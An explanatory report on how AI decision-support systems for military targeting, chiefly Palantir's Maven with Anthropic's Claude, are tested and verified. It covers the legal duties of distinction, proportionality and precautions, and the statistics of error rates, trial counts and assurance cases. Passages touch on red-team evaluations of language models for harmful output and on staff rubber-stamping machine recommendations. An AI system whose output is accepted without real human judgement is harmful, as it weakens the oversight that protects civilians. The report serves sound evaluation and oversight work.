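# Testing and verifying AI decision support for combat, and the legal standing of decisions made with it

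## What AI decision support does in targeting and which rules apply

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to inform or recommend a military decision that a person formally takes. Armed forces use such systems to sort intelligence, nominate targets and draft plans of attack. Computers have helped with this work for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes a typical task for the older systems, calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a formula that returns the same answer every time. The newer systems extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and nobody can check them by reading a formula, so armed forces have to test them. The tests also matter legally, because the law of war obliges an attacker to check a target before striking it. Lawyers call this check "verification",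 a word engineers use for testing the system.

### One building in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the staff process that runs from setting objectives through finding and approving targets to assessing the strike. National doctrines divide it differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several of these doctrines into four phases: goals, target identification, mission execution, and assessment. It adds that in practice the phases overlap and loop back.

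In a hypothetical case, lorries come and go after dark at a long shed on the edge of a town. The shed is either a garage for rocket launchers or a food wholesaler's store, and nobody at headquarters knows which. Testers call its actual status the ground truth, and they score a system's output against it.

The cycle starts when commanders set a goal, such as stopping rocket fire on a port, before anyone has looked at the shed. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support in this phase is still mostly an aspiration, though wargames run with AI may influence the goals indirectly.

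The next step is detection, in which an image-recognition program scans drone footage and draws a box around the lorries. An analyst with hundreds of hours of footage to cover may never look at anything outside the boxes. The software can also find things that people miss. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, retells The Intercept's account of a 2019 case at Barisha, in Syria, where American software picked out a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground ordered a strike based on that detection.

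The program then classifies what it has found, giving it a label such as "rocket launcher" and perhaps a confidence figure. If the lorries carry flour, the label is a false positive, meaning a civilian object or person wrongly classed as a military target. The next step is nomination, in which the shed goes on a list of proposed targets and the software may rank it. Staff who work down the list from the top adopt that ranking, whether or not they would have chosen it.

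Next, a specialist estimates how many civilians a bomb would endanger, and a military lawyer advises. Software can map the critical infrastructure nearby or suggest a munition; Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing one. If the map omits the clinic next door, the lawyer's advice will too. The commander who approves the strike reads a short brief, which a language model may have helped write. During the strike, software can track the lorries and suggest which aircraft to use.

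The last step is damage assessment, in which a program compares images from before and after the strike and reports whether the roof has fallen in. It would count a flattened food store as destroyed just as it would a flattened launcher garage, so a damage report will not by itself correct the false positive that led to the strike.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the human signature

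An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If such a weapon misidentified the flour lorries as launchers, it would fire on them unless something intervened. With decision support, the same mistake does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. The same hardware can fall under either definition, depending on a setting. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence system, which has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself.

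Diplomacy has concentrated on autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on them, Banner and Backbone reported. The UN's description of these weapons covers only systems that engage targets without a human operator's intervention, so a treaty based on it would not have applied to the software that put the shed on a list.

Officials answer worries about that software by pointing to the person who approves the target. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, as quoted in Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Palantir, the company that builds the main American system, also says that people select and approve the targets. Both statements may be accurate and still leave open how much the software determined. By the time the commander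 signs for the shed, software may have determined which buildings anyone examined, what label this one carried, where it stood in the queue and what the brief contained. The signature records who made the decision, but to tell how much judgement went into it, one would want to know how long the commander had and whether she saw any evidence that had not come through the same software.

Speed and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, make this worse. Blanchard and Bruun warn that in the worst case the operator passively approves recommendations and the decision-support system effectively works as an autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust even the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement, which has yet to be shown. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over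 the use of force" but, as Lyngaas notes, leaves "appropriate" open to interpretation.

### The Maven Smart System in 2026

The most heavily used system of this kind is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by sorting drone footage. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that the system now merges radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposes a course of action, including which munition to use. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* says the operator's screen shows yellow boxes around potential targets, blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and a recommender that matches weapons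 to targets. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, has praised the system for doing in one place what used to take eight or nine. For the imagined shed, this means that detection, nomination, choice of weapon and damage assessment could all run through one product, and one wrong entry in its data could affect all of them.

Maven had more than 20,000 active users in May 2025, according to Today Headline's *Pentagon boosts budget for Palantir's AI software in major expansion*, and it has spread since. Every American combatant command has it. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to all Marine Corps commands, including the reserves. NATO's Allied Command Operations also uses it, and Poland signed a five-year contract on 27 November, according to a later issue of Banner and Backbone's *This Week in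 Palantalk*. Many users never choose a target. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* lists logistics, force readiness and budgeting among the newer uses, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) describes tools that summarise diplomatic cables and cargo flows.

During the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven contained Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, which is a program that generates text from patterns learned from vast amounts of writing. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* cites a BBC account that analysts organised imagery in Maven, and Claude and other models then processed it for tasks such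 as identifying potential targets. Officials also used the technology for one-page briefs that went up the chain of command. Much of this detail comes from unnamed sources, but Stanley confirmed on the record in March that American forces were using Anthropic products in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

The Pentagon announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, after a dispute over the company's refusal to allow mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The BBC's sources said Claude was still in use the week before. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March, citing one source, that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude. Anyone using test results for Maven should therefore check which version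 was tested, because a trial from the spring describes a system with a different language model.

All figures for the scale of use come from officials. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Defense officials cited by Terrill say that American forces used Maven to identify over 2,000 targets that they bombed in the first 96 hours, and that the system processes some 6 million pages of text a day. Reports differ on the often-repeated figure of 1,000 an hour. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, head of the agency that then oversaw Maven, said in March 2026 that the system can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Ten months earlier, Today Headline quoted him describing a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target, as a goal of Army leaders.

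Tom's Hardware also reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If a staff of that size met the Army's aim, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. This figure is a calculation, not an observation of how anyone worked in Iran, but it gives an idea of how much review a signature might represent at that pace.

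None of these numbers is an error rate. They do not show how many targets Maven proposed, how many the staff rejected, or how many of those struck were civilian. The school in Minab was a civilian site, but it remains unclear what role, if any, AI played in that strike.

### What "verified" can mean

The table sets out the terms that people most often confuse, with invented figures for the shed.

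| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | Gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions and judging the data against stated criteria | Testers run the launcher-recognition software on 1,000 images of sheds whose contents they know |
| System verification | Checking that a system meets its specification | The specification demands 90% correct labels on daylight images of desert depots; the software achieves 94% |
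| System validation | Checking that a system serves its intended use | The staff need it at night over towns, where it achieves 70% |
| Certification | A formal statement by an authority that a system meets stated requirements for a stated use | An authority approves it for desert depots by day |
| Target verification | The attacker's legal duty to do everything feasible to confirm that a target is a military objective | An officer looks for further evidence about this shed, tonight |

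The software in the example passes system verification because the engineers built what the specification described, but it fails system validation because the specification described the wrong job. The certificate is valid but does not cover the shed, which lies outside the operating envelope, the set of conditions (terrain, weather, sensors, enemy behaviour, tempo) for which someone has made a performance claim.

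Even if the shed stood in the desert, in daylight, the 94% would only measure the software's accuracy across a thousand images. The officer needs to know about one building, which may be among the 6% that the software gets wrong. Conversely, if reconnaissance troops have watched launchers drive into the shed, an officer can fulfil the duty of target verification even though the software that first proposed the shed never passed any test.

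### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, applies to an attack that software recommended just as it does to any other. It holds commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but, as Lyngaas reports, sets no explicit limits on where AI may be used in the process. Blanchard and Bruun find broad agreement that people may rely on automated tools to inform their legal judgements and that this reliance has limits, but where those limits lie is unsettled.

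Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects. A building is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The timing matters for any system that draws on stored data, because having held launchers last year does not make a shed a target today.

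Proportionality applies once the target is military. Suppose the launchers are there and families are in the houses behind them. The attack is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian deaths, injuries and damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so the number of people actually killed does not determine whether the attack was lawful. Software can help estimate how many people sleep in those houses, but whether the expected harm is excessive is a value judgement, and the law gives no formula for making it.

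Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also take feasible precautions, meaning those practicable in the circumstances at the time. They must verify the target, choose weapons and timing that reduce harm to civilians, give effective warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

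Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these rules, mainly in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57. It binds the more than 170 states that have joined it, including Britain, France, Poland, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. In the 2026 war, these three states therefore owed these duties under customary law rather than the Protocol. Customary law binds states because they generally follow a rule and accept it as law. The core of all three rules is customary law, which the United States accepts. Treaty and custom differ in the details of the rules and in duties such as the Protocol's Article 36 review of new weapons, whose application to decision support is unsettled.

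### Four questions inside "legal validity"

No authority certifies wartime decisions as legally valid. A lawyer's opinion before a strike is advice, and certification covers a system, not the decisions a commander makes with it. Someone who asks whether a decision made with AI was "legally valid" may mean any of four things.

- **Was the attack lawful?** The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions decide this, applied to the information reasonably available at the time.
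- **Was the decision-maker authorised?** This depends on national law, orders and rules of engagement. A captain who destroys a real launcher garage without the general's approval that his orders require has disobeyed those orders, and may have broken no rule of humanitarian law.
- **Is a person criminally liable?** A prosecutor must prove a state of mind as well as an act, for example that the accused intentionally directed an attack at civilians. An honest mistake about what the shed contained will usually defeat that charge.
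- **Is the state responsible?** It is if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. A state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their orders, and nobody has to identify a guilty individual first.

The answers can differ for the same strike. Suppose the shed was in fact the food store. The commander had authority to approve the attack and sincerely believed the brief, but a drone was free that evening, and an hour of watching would have shown workers loading flour. The decision was authorised but probably unlawful, because nobody made a feasible check. If it was unlawful, the state is responsible. A conviction for deliberately attacking civilians would still be very hard to get.

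## Defining the claim to be tested and the number of trials

Suppose the maker of the launcher-recognition software tells an army that the product is reliable. No trial could prove this wrong, because the statement doesn't specify a task, place or number. The tester has to turn it into a claim that a limited number of trials could refute. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI systems, but someone still has to decide what each test should show. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises testers to work with the people who write the requirements, because a requirement that is testable in principle may still be impractical to test.

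### From "reliable" to a testable claim

The claim needs to state the software's function, the one job it does in the test. For the shed, the job might be to process drone footage of a building and either flag it as a launcher garage or leave it unflagged. Jobs can change once a system is in service. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) note in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that operators experimenting with Maven turned it from video analysis to targeting. Test results for the old job are weak evidence for the new one. A lorry wrongly boxed in a video wastes a few seconds of an analyst's time, but a shed wrongly nominated as a target can end up on a strike list.

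The claim also needs an operating envelope, the conditions under which it is meant to hold. For the shed, it might cover towns on one stretch of coast, at night, in infrared footage from below 4,000 metres, in no more than light haze, with an enemy who hides launchers indoors but does not disguise them as lorries. The enemy can move outside these limits overnight, for example by starting to disguise launchers, even if the weather stays within them for a month.

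Then the tester decides which errors count. The software can flag a food store, which is a false positive, or pass over a real launcher, which is a miss. These errors endanger different people, so each needs its own limit. The tester also needs a rule for borderline outputs, such as whether "possible launcher, 55%" counts as a flag. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint about probing language models for harmful output, Kaur (2026) points out that an error rate depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so a stricter rule gives the same model a higher rate. The rate also depends on the unit counted. A building that stays in view for 1,000 frames gives the software 1,000 chances to flag it, so a rate per frame will look far better than a rate per building.

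No treaty sets a tolerable error rate. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, say that whether a 5% error rate is tolerable depends on the use, such as whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only offers recommendations. The number of targets also matters. At the early pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, three or four civilian sites would be targeted each day if they made up 1% of targets, and about one every three days if they made up 0.1%.

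The last element is a confidence level, because a bad system can pass its tests by luck. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives the usual meaning of 95% confidence in a limit, which is that software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests. This differs from a 95% probability that the software meets the limit, which would also depend on what one had reason to believe before testing.

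A claim with all five elements might read: "On infrared footage of these towns at night, from below 4,000 metres and in no more than light haze, version 4.2 wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 100 civilian buildings, at 95% confidence." A few hundred trials could refute this claim.

### What a readiness level leaves out

The Pentagon and other agencies have long rated a technology's maturity with a single number, the technology readiness level. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the actual system has worked successfully in operations. A prototype demonstrated in an operational environment reaches level 7. Browne and Bailey argue that an AI model could reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike those in its training data.

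The scale suits hardware, which tends to fail in ways that engineers can predict and repeat. If a radio works in one desert, engineers know enough about heat and dust to say whether it will work in another. They have no such theory for software trained on examples. It may do very well on scenes that resemble its training images and badly on others, and it is hard to predict where its performance will drop. Launcher software trained and demonstrated at desert depots would reach level 7 without being tested over a town at night.

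The level 7 failure in their article is hypothetical, but the scale does have this gap. A readiness level records where a demonstration took place, and not how many trials there were, how many errors occurred or what the training data covered. Browne and Bailey propose adding five criteria, including data readiness and "justified confidence", meaning well-evidenced assurance that the system will perform within acceptable risk. They leave decision-makers to judge what risk is acceptable, so their framework still needs a numerical claim.

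### Base rates and the share of flags that are right

The share of flagged objects that are military depends on the base rate, which is the share of military objects among everything the software scans. If software detects 90% of military objects and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones, then in a scan of 10,000 objects, of which 100 are military, it would flag about 90 military objects and 99 civilian ones, so more than half of the flagged objects would be civilian.

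| | Military | Civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 flags, 90 (48%) are correct, so without other information, a flagged building is slightly more likely to be civilian than not. The software still labelled 98.9% of all objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%.

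The general formula, with π for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate on civilian objects, is:

share of flags that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

With the same software, 91% of the flags would be right if 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were military, but only 8% would be right if 10 were. On a test range where half the objects were launchers, 99% would be right. A published accuracy figure therefore means little to a commander unless she knows the mix of objects it was measured on.

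The staff can also use the formula in reverse to set the tolerated rate. Suppose they want nine flags in ten to be right and expect one object in a hundred to be military. The 90 correct flags then allow about 10 false ones among 9,900 civilian objects, so the false-alarm rate can be no higher than about 0.1%. The limit of 1 in 100 in the example claim is ten times too high. A later check could make up the difference if it removed nine in ten of the false flags and none of the correct ones, but someone would have to measure whether it did.

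### How many trials without an error

Let p be the tolerated error rate and C the required confidence. Software that errs at exactly the rate p gets through one trial without an error with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one gives no clue to the outcome of another, it gets through n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this chance of a lucky pass to be no more than 1 − C:

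(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without an error, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which is rounded up. For a limit of 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995 error-free trials. When no errors occur, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives roughly the highest error rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

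Each of these trials must involve a civilian object, because only a civilian object can produce a false positive. Testers need a separate sample of real launchers to measure the detection rate. They can combine the two samples in any proportion, as long as they then apply the base rate they expect in the field. They must also know what every object actually is, so they use ranges and archives and cannot rely on counting strikes in a war.

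The number of trials needed rises quickly with each error observed. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, gives the general formula, which adds up the probabilities of seeing zero errors, one error and so on, up to the number observed. If the launcher software makes three errors in 299 trials, its observed error rate is 1.0%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.6%. The table, calculated with the same formula, shows how many independent trials are needed to support a given limit on the error rate at 95% confidence.

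| Tolerated error rate | No errors | One error | Three errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 76 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 773 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 7,752 |

The tester has to choose a column before the trials begin. If the tester plans 299 trials, sees an error, and keeps adding trials until the bound looks acceptable, a bad system gets several chances to pass, and the true confidence is below 95%. Retraining the software on the image it got wrong and rerunning the same 299 images is worse, because that image is now part of the training data. But a plan that allows no errors will often reject good software. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the 1% limit, would still make at least one error in 299 trials about 45% of the time. An army that does not want to reject such systems needs a larger test that permits a few errors.

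The 95% figure is only a convention. Kaur shows how to derive the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of error would be. Someone who considers releasing an unsafe system a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should want evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold. It takes 915 trials without an error to distinguish a 0.5% error rate from a 1% rate with evidence that strong, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.05% from 0.1%.

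Comparing the error rates of two versions of a system takes more trials than showing that one version's error rate is below a limit. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. An army that replaces the language model in a targeting system and wants to know whether the new one errs half as often will need thousands of trials, even if a few hundred were enough to approve the old one.

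Trials cannot measure how often very rare errors occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that they kill no more often than human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. A claim that targeting software practically never selects a hospital as a target has the same problem, because trials that sample buildings at random would hardly ever include a hospital. Testers can deliberately collect hospitals and run the software on them, but the results then support a claim only about the hospitals in that collection.

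### What dependence costs

A tester who wants 300 images of civilian sheds will probably visit 30 sheds and take ten images of each, because it is cheaper than visiting 300. If the software mistakes one shed's ribbed roof for a launcher in one image, it will probably make the same mistake in several of the other nine. Because results from the same shed are correlated, 300 correct results from 30 sheds are weaker evidence than 300 correct results from 300 different sheds.

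The standard correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of images per site, and ρ is the correlation between results within a site, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (all results at a site agree). With ten images per site and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 300 images are worth about 300 / 5.5 ≈ 55 independent trials. At a correlation of 1, they would be worth 30, one for each site. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains this for groups of related questions in tests of language models.

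Adding sites helps much more than adding images of the same sites. With a correlation of 0.5 between images of the same site, 30 sites can provide the equivalent of at most 60 independent trials, however many images the tester uses. Single images of 300 unrelated sites would count as 300 trials. At ten images per site, the tester needs 165 sites to reach the equivalent of 299 independent trials.

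The figure of 55 is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting it into the exact formula for confidence bounds. Doing so gives an upper bound of about 5% after 300 images with no errors. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the error rate vary from site to site and gives about 3.4% with the same inputs. Both bounds are well above the 1% obtained by treating the images as independent. A test without errors also contains no information about ρ, because all the results are identical, so the tester has to take a cautious value from earlier runs in which the software made mistakes.

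If a report leaves out the unit of counting, readers may be unable to make the correction. Kaur gives the example of the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model. On 4 of 328 prompts, the model gave a response that testers judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Counted by prompt, the 95% interval is 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers had drawn five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the document does not give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the rate that concerns users because they receive responses.

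The outcome of one trial can also depend on the trials before it. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how failures cluster when a system's inputs drift into a region that it handles badly and stay there for a while. A drone that handles one kind of shed badly, for example, may fail repeatedly on a street of them. An early failure may also corrupt the software's internal state and make the next failure more likely, and the same could be true of an AI agent that keeps a memory between runs. Salako and Zhao find that in some scenarios an assessor should have less confidence in a system after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. This is because a long run without failures could also come from trials that were near-copies of one another, while a few scattered failures are evidence that the trials differed.

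### One sample for each condition

If the claim covers desert and town, by day and by night, there are four conditions, and a tester who divides 299 trials evenly has about 75 in each. If there are no errors, the 299 trials support an error rate below 1% for that mixture of conditions. For towns at night alone, the 75 error-free trials support only a rate below about 4%.

An average error rate can also hide a failure in one condition. Software that never errs in three of the conditions but wrongly flags 3% of civilian buildings in towns at night has an average error rate of 0.75%. It satisfies a claim of "below 1%" but is unfit for a mission in towns at night. Supporting a separate 1% claim for each of the four conditions takes 4 × 299 = 1,196 error-free trials.

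Three kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day and night, and three sensors make 72 combinations and require 21,528 trials, even without varying the enemy's behaviour. With older systems, testers avoid this by interpolation, testing at a few points and using theory to predict results between them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says comprehensive testing of a system with very many possible states is feasible only when testers can describe its performance envelope well enough to interpolate. Machine-learning systems lack the underlying theory, and small changes in their inputs often produce chaotic changes in their outputs. Good results in clear air and in thick haze are therefore weak evidence that such a system will perform well in light haze.

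Assaad and Dorsey consider it almost impossible to assemble a dataset that captures every aspect of a battlefield, where civilians come and go and terrain and population differ from place to place. The practical answer is to narrow the claim to what the sample can support. An army that can run 1,200 trials may claim a 1% limit for four conditions, and it should tell its operators that the other 68 are untested.

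### What earlier tests can add

A programme that needs 1,196 trials can sometimes count earlier results towards that total. If the same version of the software has already completed 200 independent trials without error in the same conditions, it needs only 99 more to reach 299. But if those 200 trials took place over desert, counting them towards the trials for towns at night assumes that the software errs equally often in both settings, which is the assumption the new trials should test.

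In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor writes down a prior, a statement of how probable she considers various error rates before the test, and then updates it with the results. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) lists evidence that can justify a prior, such as long successful use in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. An assessor whose prior is more optimistic than the evidence supports can pass a bad system after very few trials.

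The conservative method in both of these papers asks for less. The assessor states only what she can defend, for example "I am 80% confident that the error rate is 0.1% or lower". The method then considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that leads to the worst conclusion. For a 1% limit, the worst case puts the 80% exactly at 0.1% and the remaining 20% just above 1%. After n clean trials, her confidence that the limit holds is at least:

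0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% at 173 trials. If she can defend only 50% confidence at the start, she needs 326 trials, more than the 299 from the formula without a prior. The totals are not strictly comparable, because a Bayesian 95% is a degree of belief about this software, while the earlier 95% described how often a test would catch bad software. Still, the weak prior in this example saves no trials. Salako and Zhao find that when an assessor doubts whether trials are independent and starts with too little confidence, more trials without a failure eventually lower her confidence in the system.

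Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, and that small departures from independence can change the result considerably. Their methods come from the assessment of safety-critical software such as reactor protection systems. If the software is retrained, the assessor must also explain why version 4.1's record should count for version 4.2. Similar architecture and training data are a reason to give that record some weight, but retraining can change behaviour on scenes that version 4.1 handled well.

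### The assurance case and its weak part

Suppose the software is tested on 299 unrelated civilian sheds in towns at night and flags none of them. An assurance case sets out the reasoning from this result to the conclusion that the software will behave the same way next month over a particular town. It consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for it, and the argument that links the two. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a digital replica of British airspace, also records the context of use and the assumptions behind each claim. For American defence systems, *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes a process that begins before testing and continues for as long as the system is in use.

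Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified the argument from test results to field use as the weak part. They cover AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools, and exclude simpler classifiers, but their account of what the argument must establish also applies to the shed software. Evidence comes from testing a particular version of a system, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, with particular measures, and each of these has to match the field. The testers ran version 4.2, but headquarters may since have installed an update. The test nights were clear, but smoke may be drifting over the town. The 299 sheds were those the testers could get access to, so they may not be typical. The trial measured whether the software flagged a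 shed, while the staff see a ranked list in which a low-confidence flag may never appear.

More trials do not correct a mismatch between test conditions and field conditions. Suppose the software wrongly flags every shed with solar panels on its roof, and only those sheds. In the region where the testers worked, one shed in a thousand has solar panels, so a sample of 299 would have about a three-in-four chance of containing none. The software would then pass, and the claim would be true for that region, where the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. In the next town, half the sheds have solar panels, so the software wrongly flags half of all sheds there. Kaur states the general result that, without an assumption linking test conditions to field conditions, a test with no errors puts no upper limit on the error rate in the field.

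Testers can partly check that assumption. Kaur compared two collections of test prompts for language models with about 9,000 real user queries, and the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Testers of the launcher software could similarly compare their images with recent reconnaissance of the town, and would probably notice the solar panels. Kaur's comparison covered ordinary users but no deliberate attackers. A comparison for military software would have the same gap, since recent images show only how the enemy has hidden launchers so far.

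Several kinds of evidence can support the same claim, but they should be combined carefully. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which concerns robots and other AI systems that act physically, warns against pooling evidence without considering whether the sources depend on each other, share causes of failure or are valid under different conditions. For example, a simulation, a field trial and the vendor's own tests are not three independent confirmations if they all drew on the same archive of launcher images, because one gap in the archive could make all three results misleading.

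Richard and colleagues conclude that the documented methods cannot support broad claims about how an agentic system will behave, but that narrower claims within a bounded mission envelope remain possible as the methods mature. Where evidence is missing, they want expiry conditions and a named owner for the remaining uncertainty. The case for the launcher software might lapse with a new software version, a new camera or the first report of a launcher disguised as a lorry, and one officer would be assigned to watch for all three.

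## Testing in exercises and in war

Testers in the trial could visit and photograph the 299 sheds at leisure, with no enemy trying to fool the software and no staff waiting for its answer. An army can bring its tests closer to war in steps. It can start with recorded data, move on to simulation and then to a field exercise with an opposing force, run the software silently beside human staff in a real operation, and finally use it live. Each step is more realistic, but it also makes it harder to find out what each target actually was, which testers need to know to score the results.

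### Recorded data and the Maven figures

Testers can run the software on recorded images whose contents they know. They can process thousands in a night and run two versions on the same images, so any difference in the scores comes from the software. Labelling accounts for most of the cost. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the images used for testing need labels at least as accurate.

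The best-known public figures on Maven come from Pentagon data on how well it recognised objects, which Bloomberg published in 2024. Katie Livingstone, who cited them in Air Force Times in March 2026, gives about 60% correct identifications for Maven and 84% for human analysts. Maven's figure fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. Maven has changed a lot since then, so the figures are dated. Livingstone does not give the number of images. She also gives no score for the analysts in bad weather, so it is unclear whether Maven's disadvantage grows or shrinks when visibility is poor. The 60% figure may also combine misses with false positives. It does not measure the accuracy of strikes, because analysts are supposed to review and validate the labels, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains.

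Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports an earlier, higher figure of about 80%, which the project's first algorithm reached a week after its combat trials began in the Middle East. The later, lower figure doesn't necessarily mean Maven got worse, because the first algorithm only had to pick out people, vehicles and types of building in footage from one kind of drone, and the later test may have been much harder.

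Success rates also vary greatly by location. According to the review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dust. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that recognised missiles well under ideal conditions but, after a subtle change, was right only about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result in 2021, blamed the training data.

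Archived data cannot show how hurried staff will use a system's output. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey argue that companies' tests of language models in static settings reveal little about military use, and that tests should cover the model together with its data, screens, operators and the surrounding command structure.

### Simulation and the DASH experiments

In a simulation, operators use the software under time pressure. The designers wrote the scenario, so they know which objects in it are hostile. They can also stage events that would be too dangerous or expensive in the field, but the simulated enemy can only do what the designers thought of.

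The US Air Force ran three such experiments in Las Vegas in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams built AI tools for one part of battle management, and military crews used them. In DASH 1, according to ExecutiveGov, the crews went through a combat scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software. The Air Force claimed that planning became seven times as fast with no more mistakes than humans made, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The comparison with unaided work is a strength of the design, but the crews had also had some practice by the second scenario. Half of them would have had to start with the new software for the experiment to separate its effect from that of practice.

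DASH 2, in July, was about choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. In the official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds, about as accurately as humans, and that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. But each company's solutions covered only about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect from the previous section reduces 6,000 solutions to the equivalent of about 40 independent trials.

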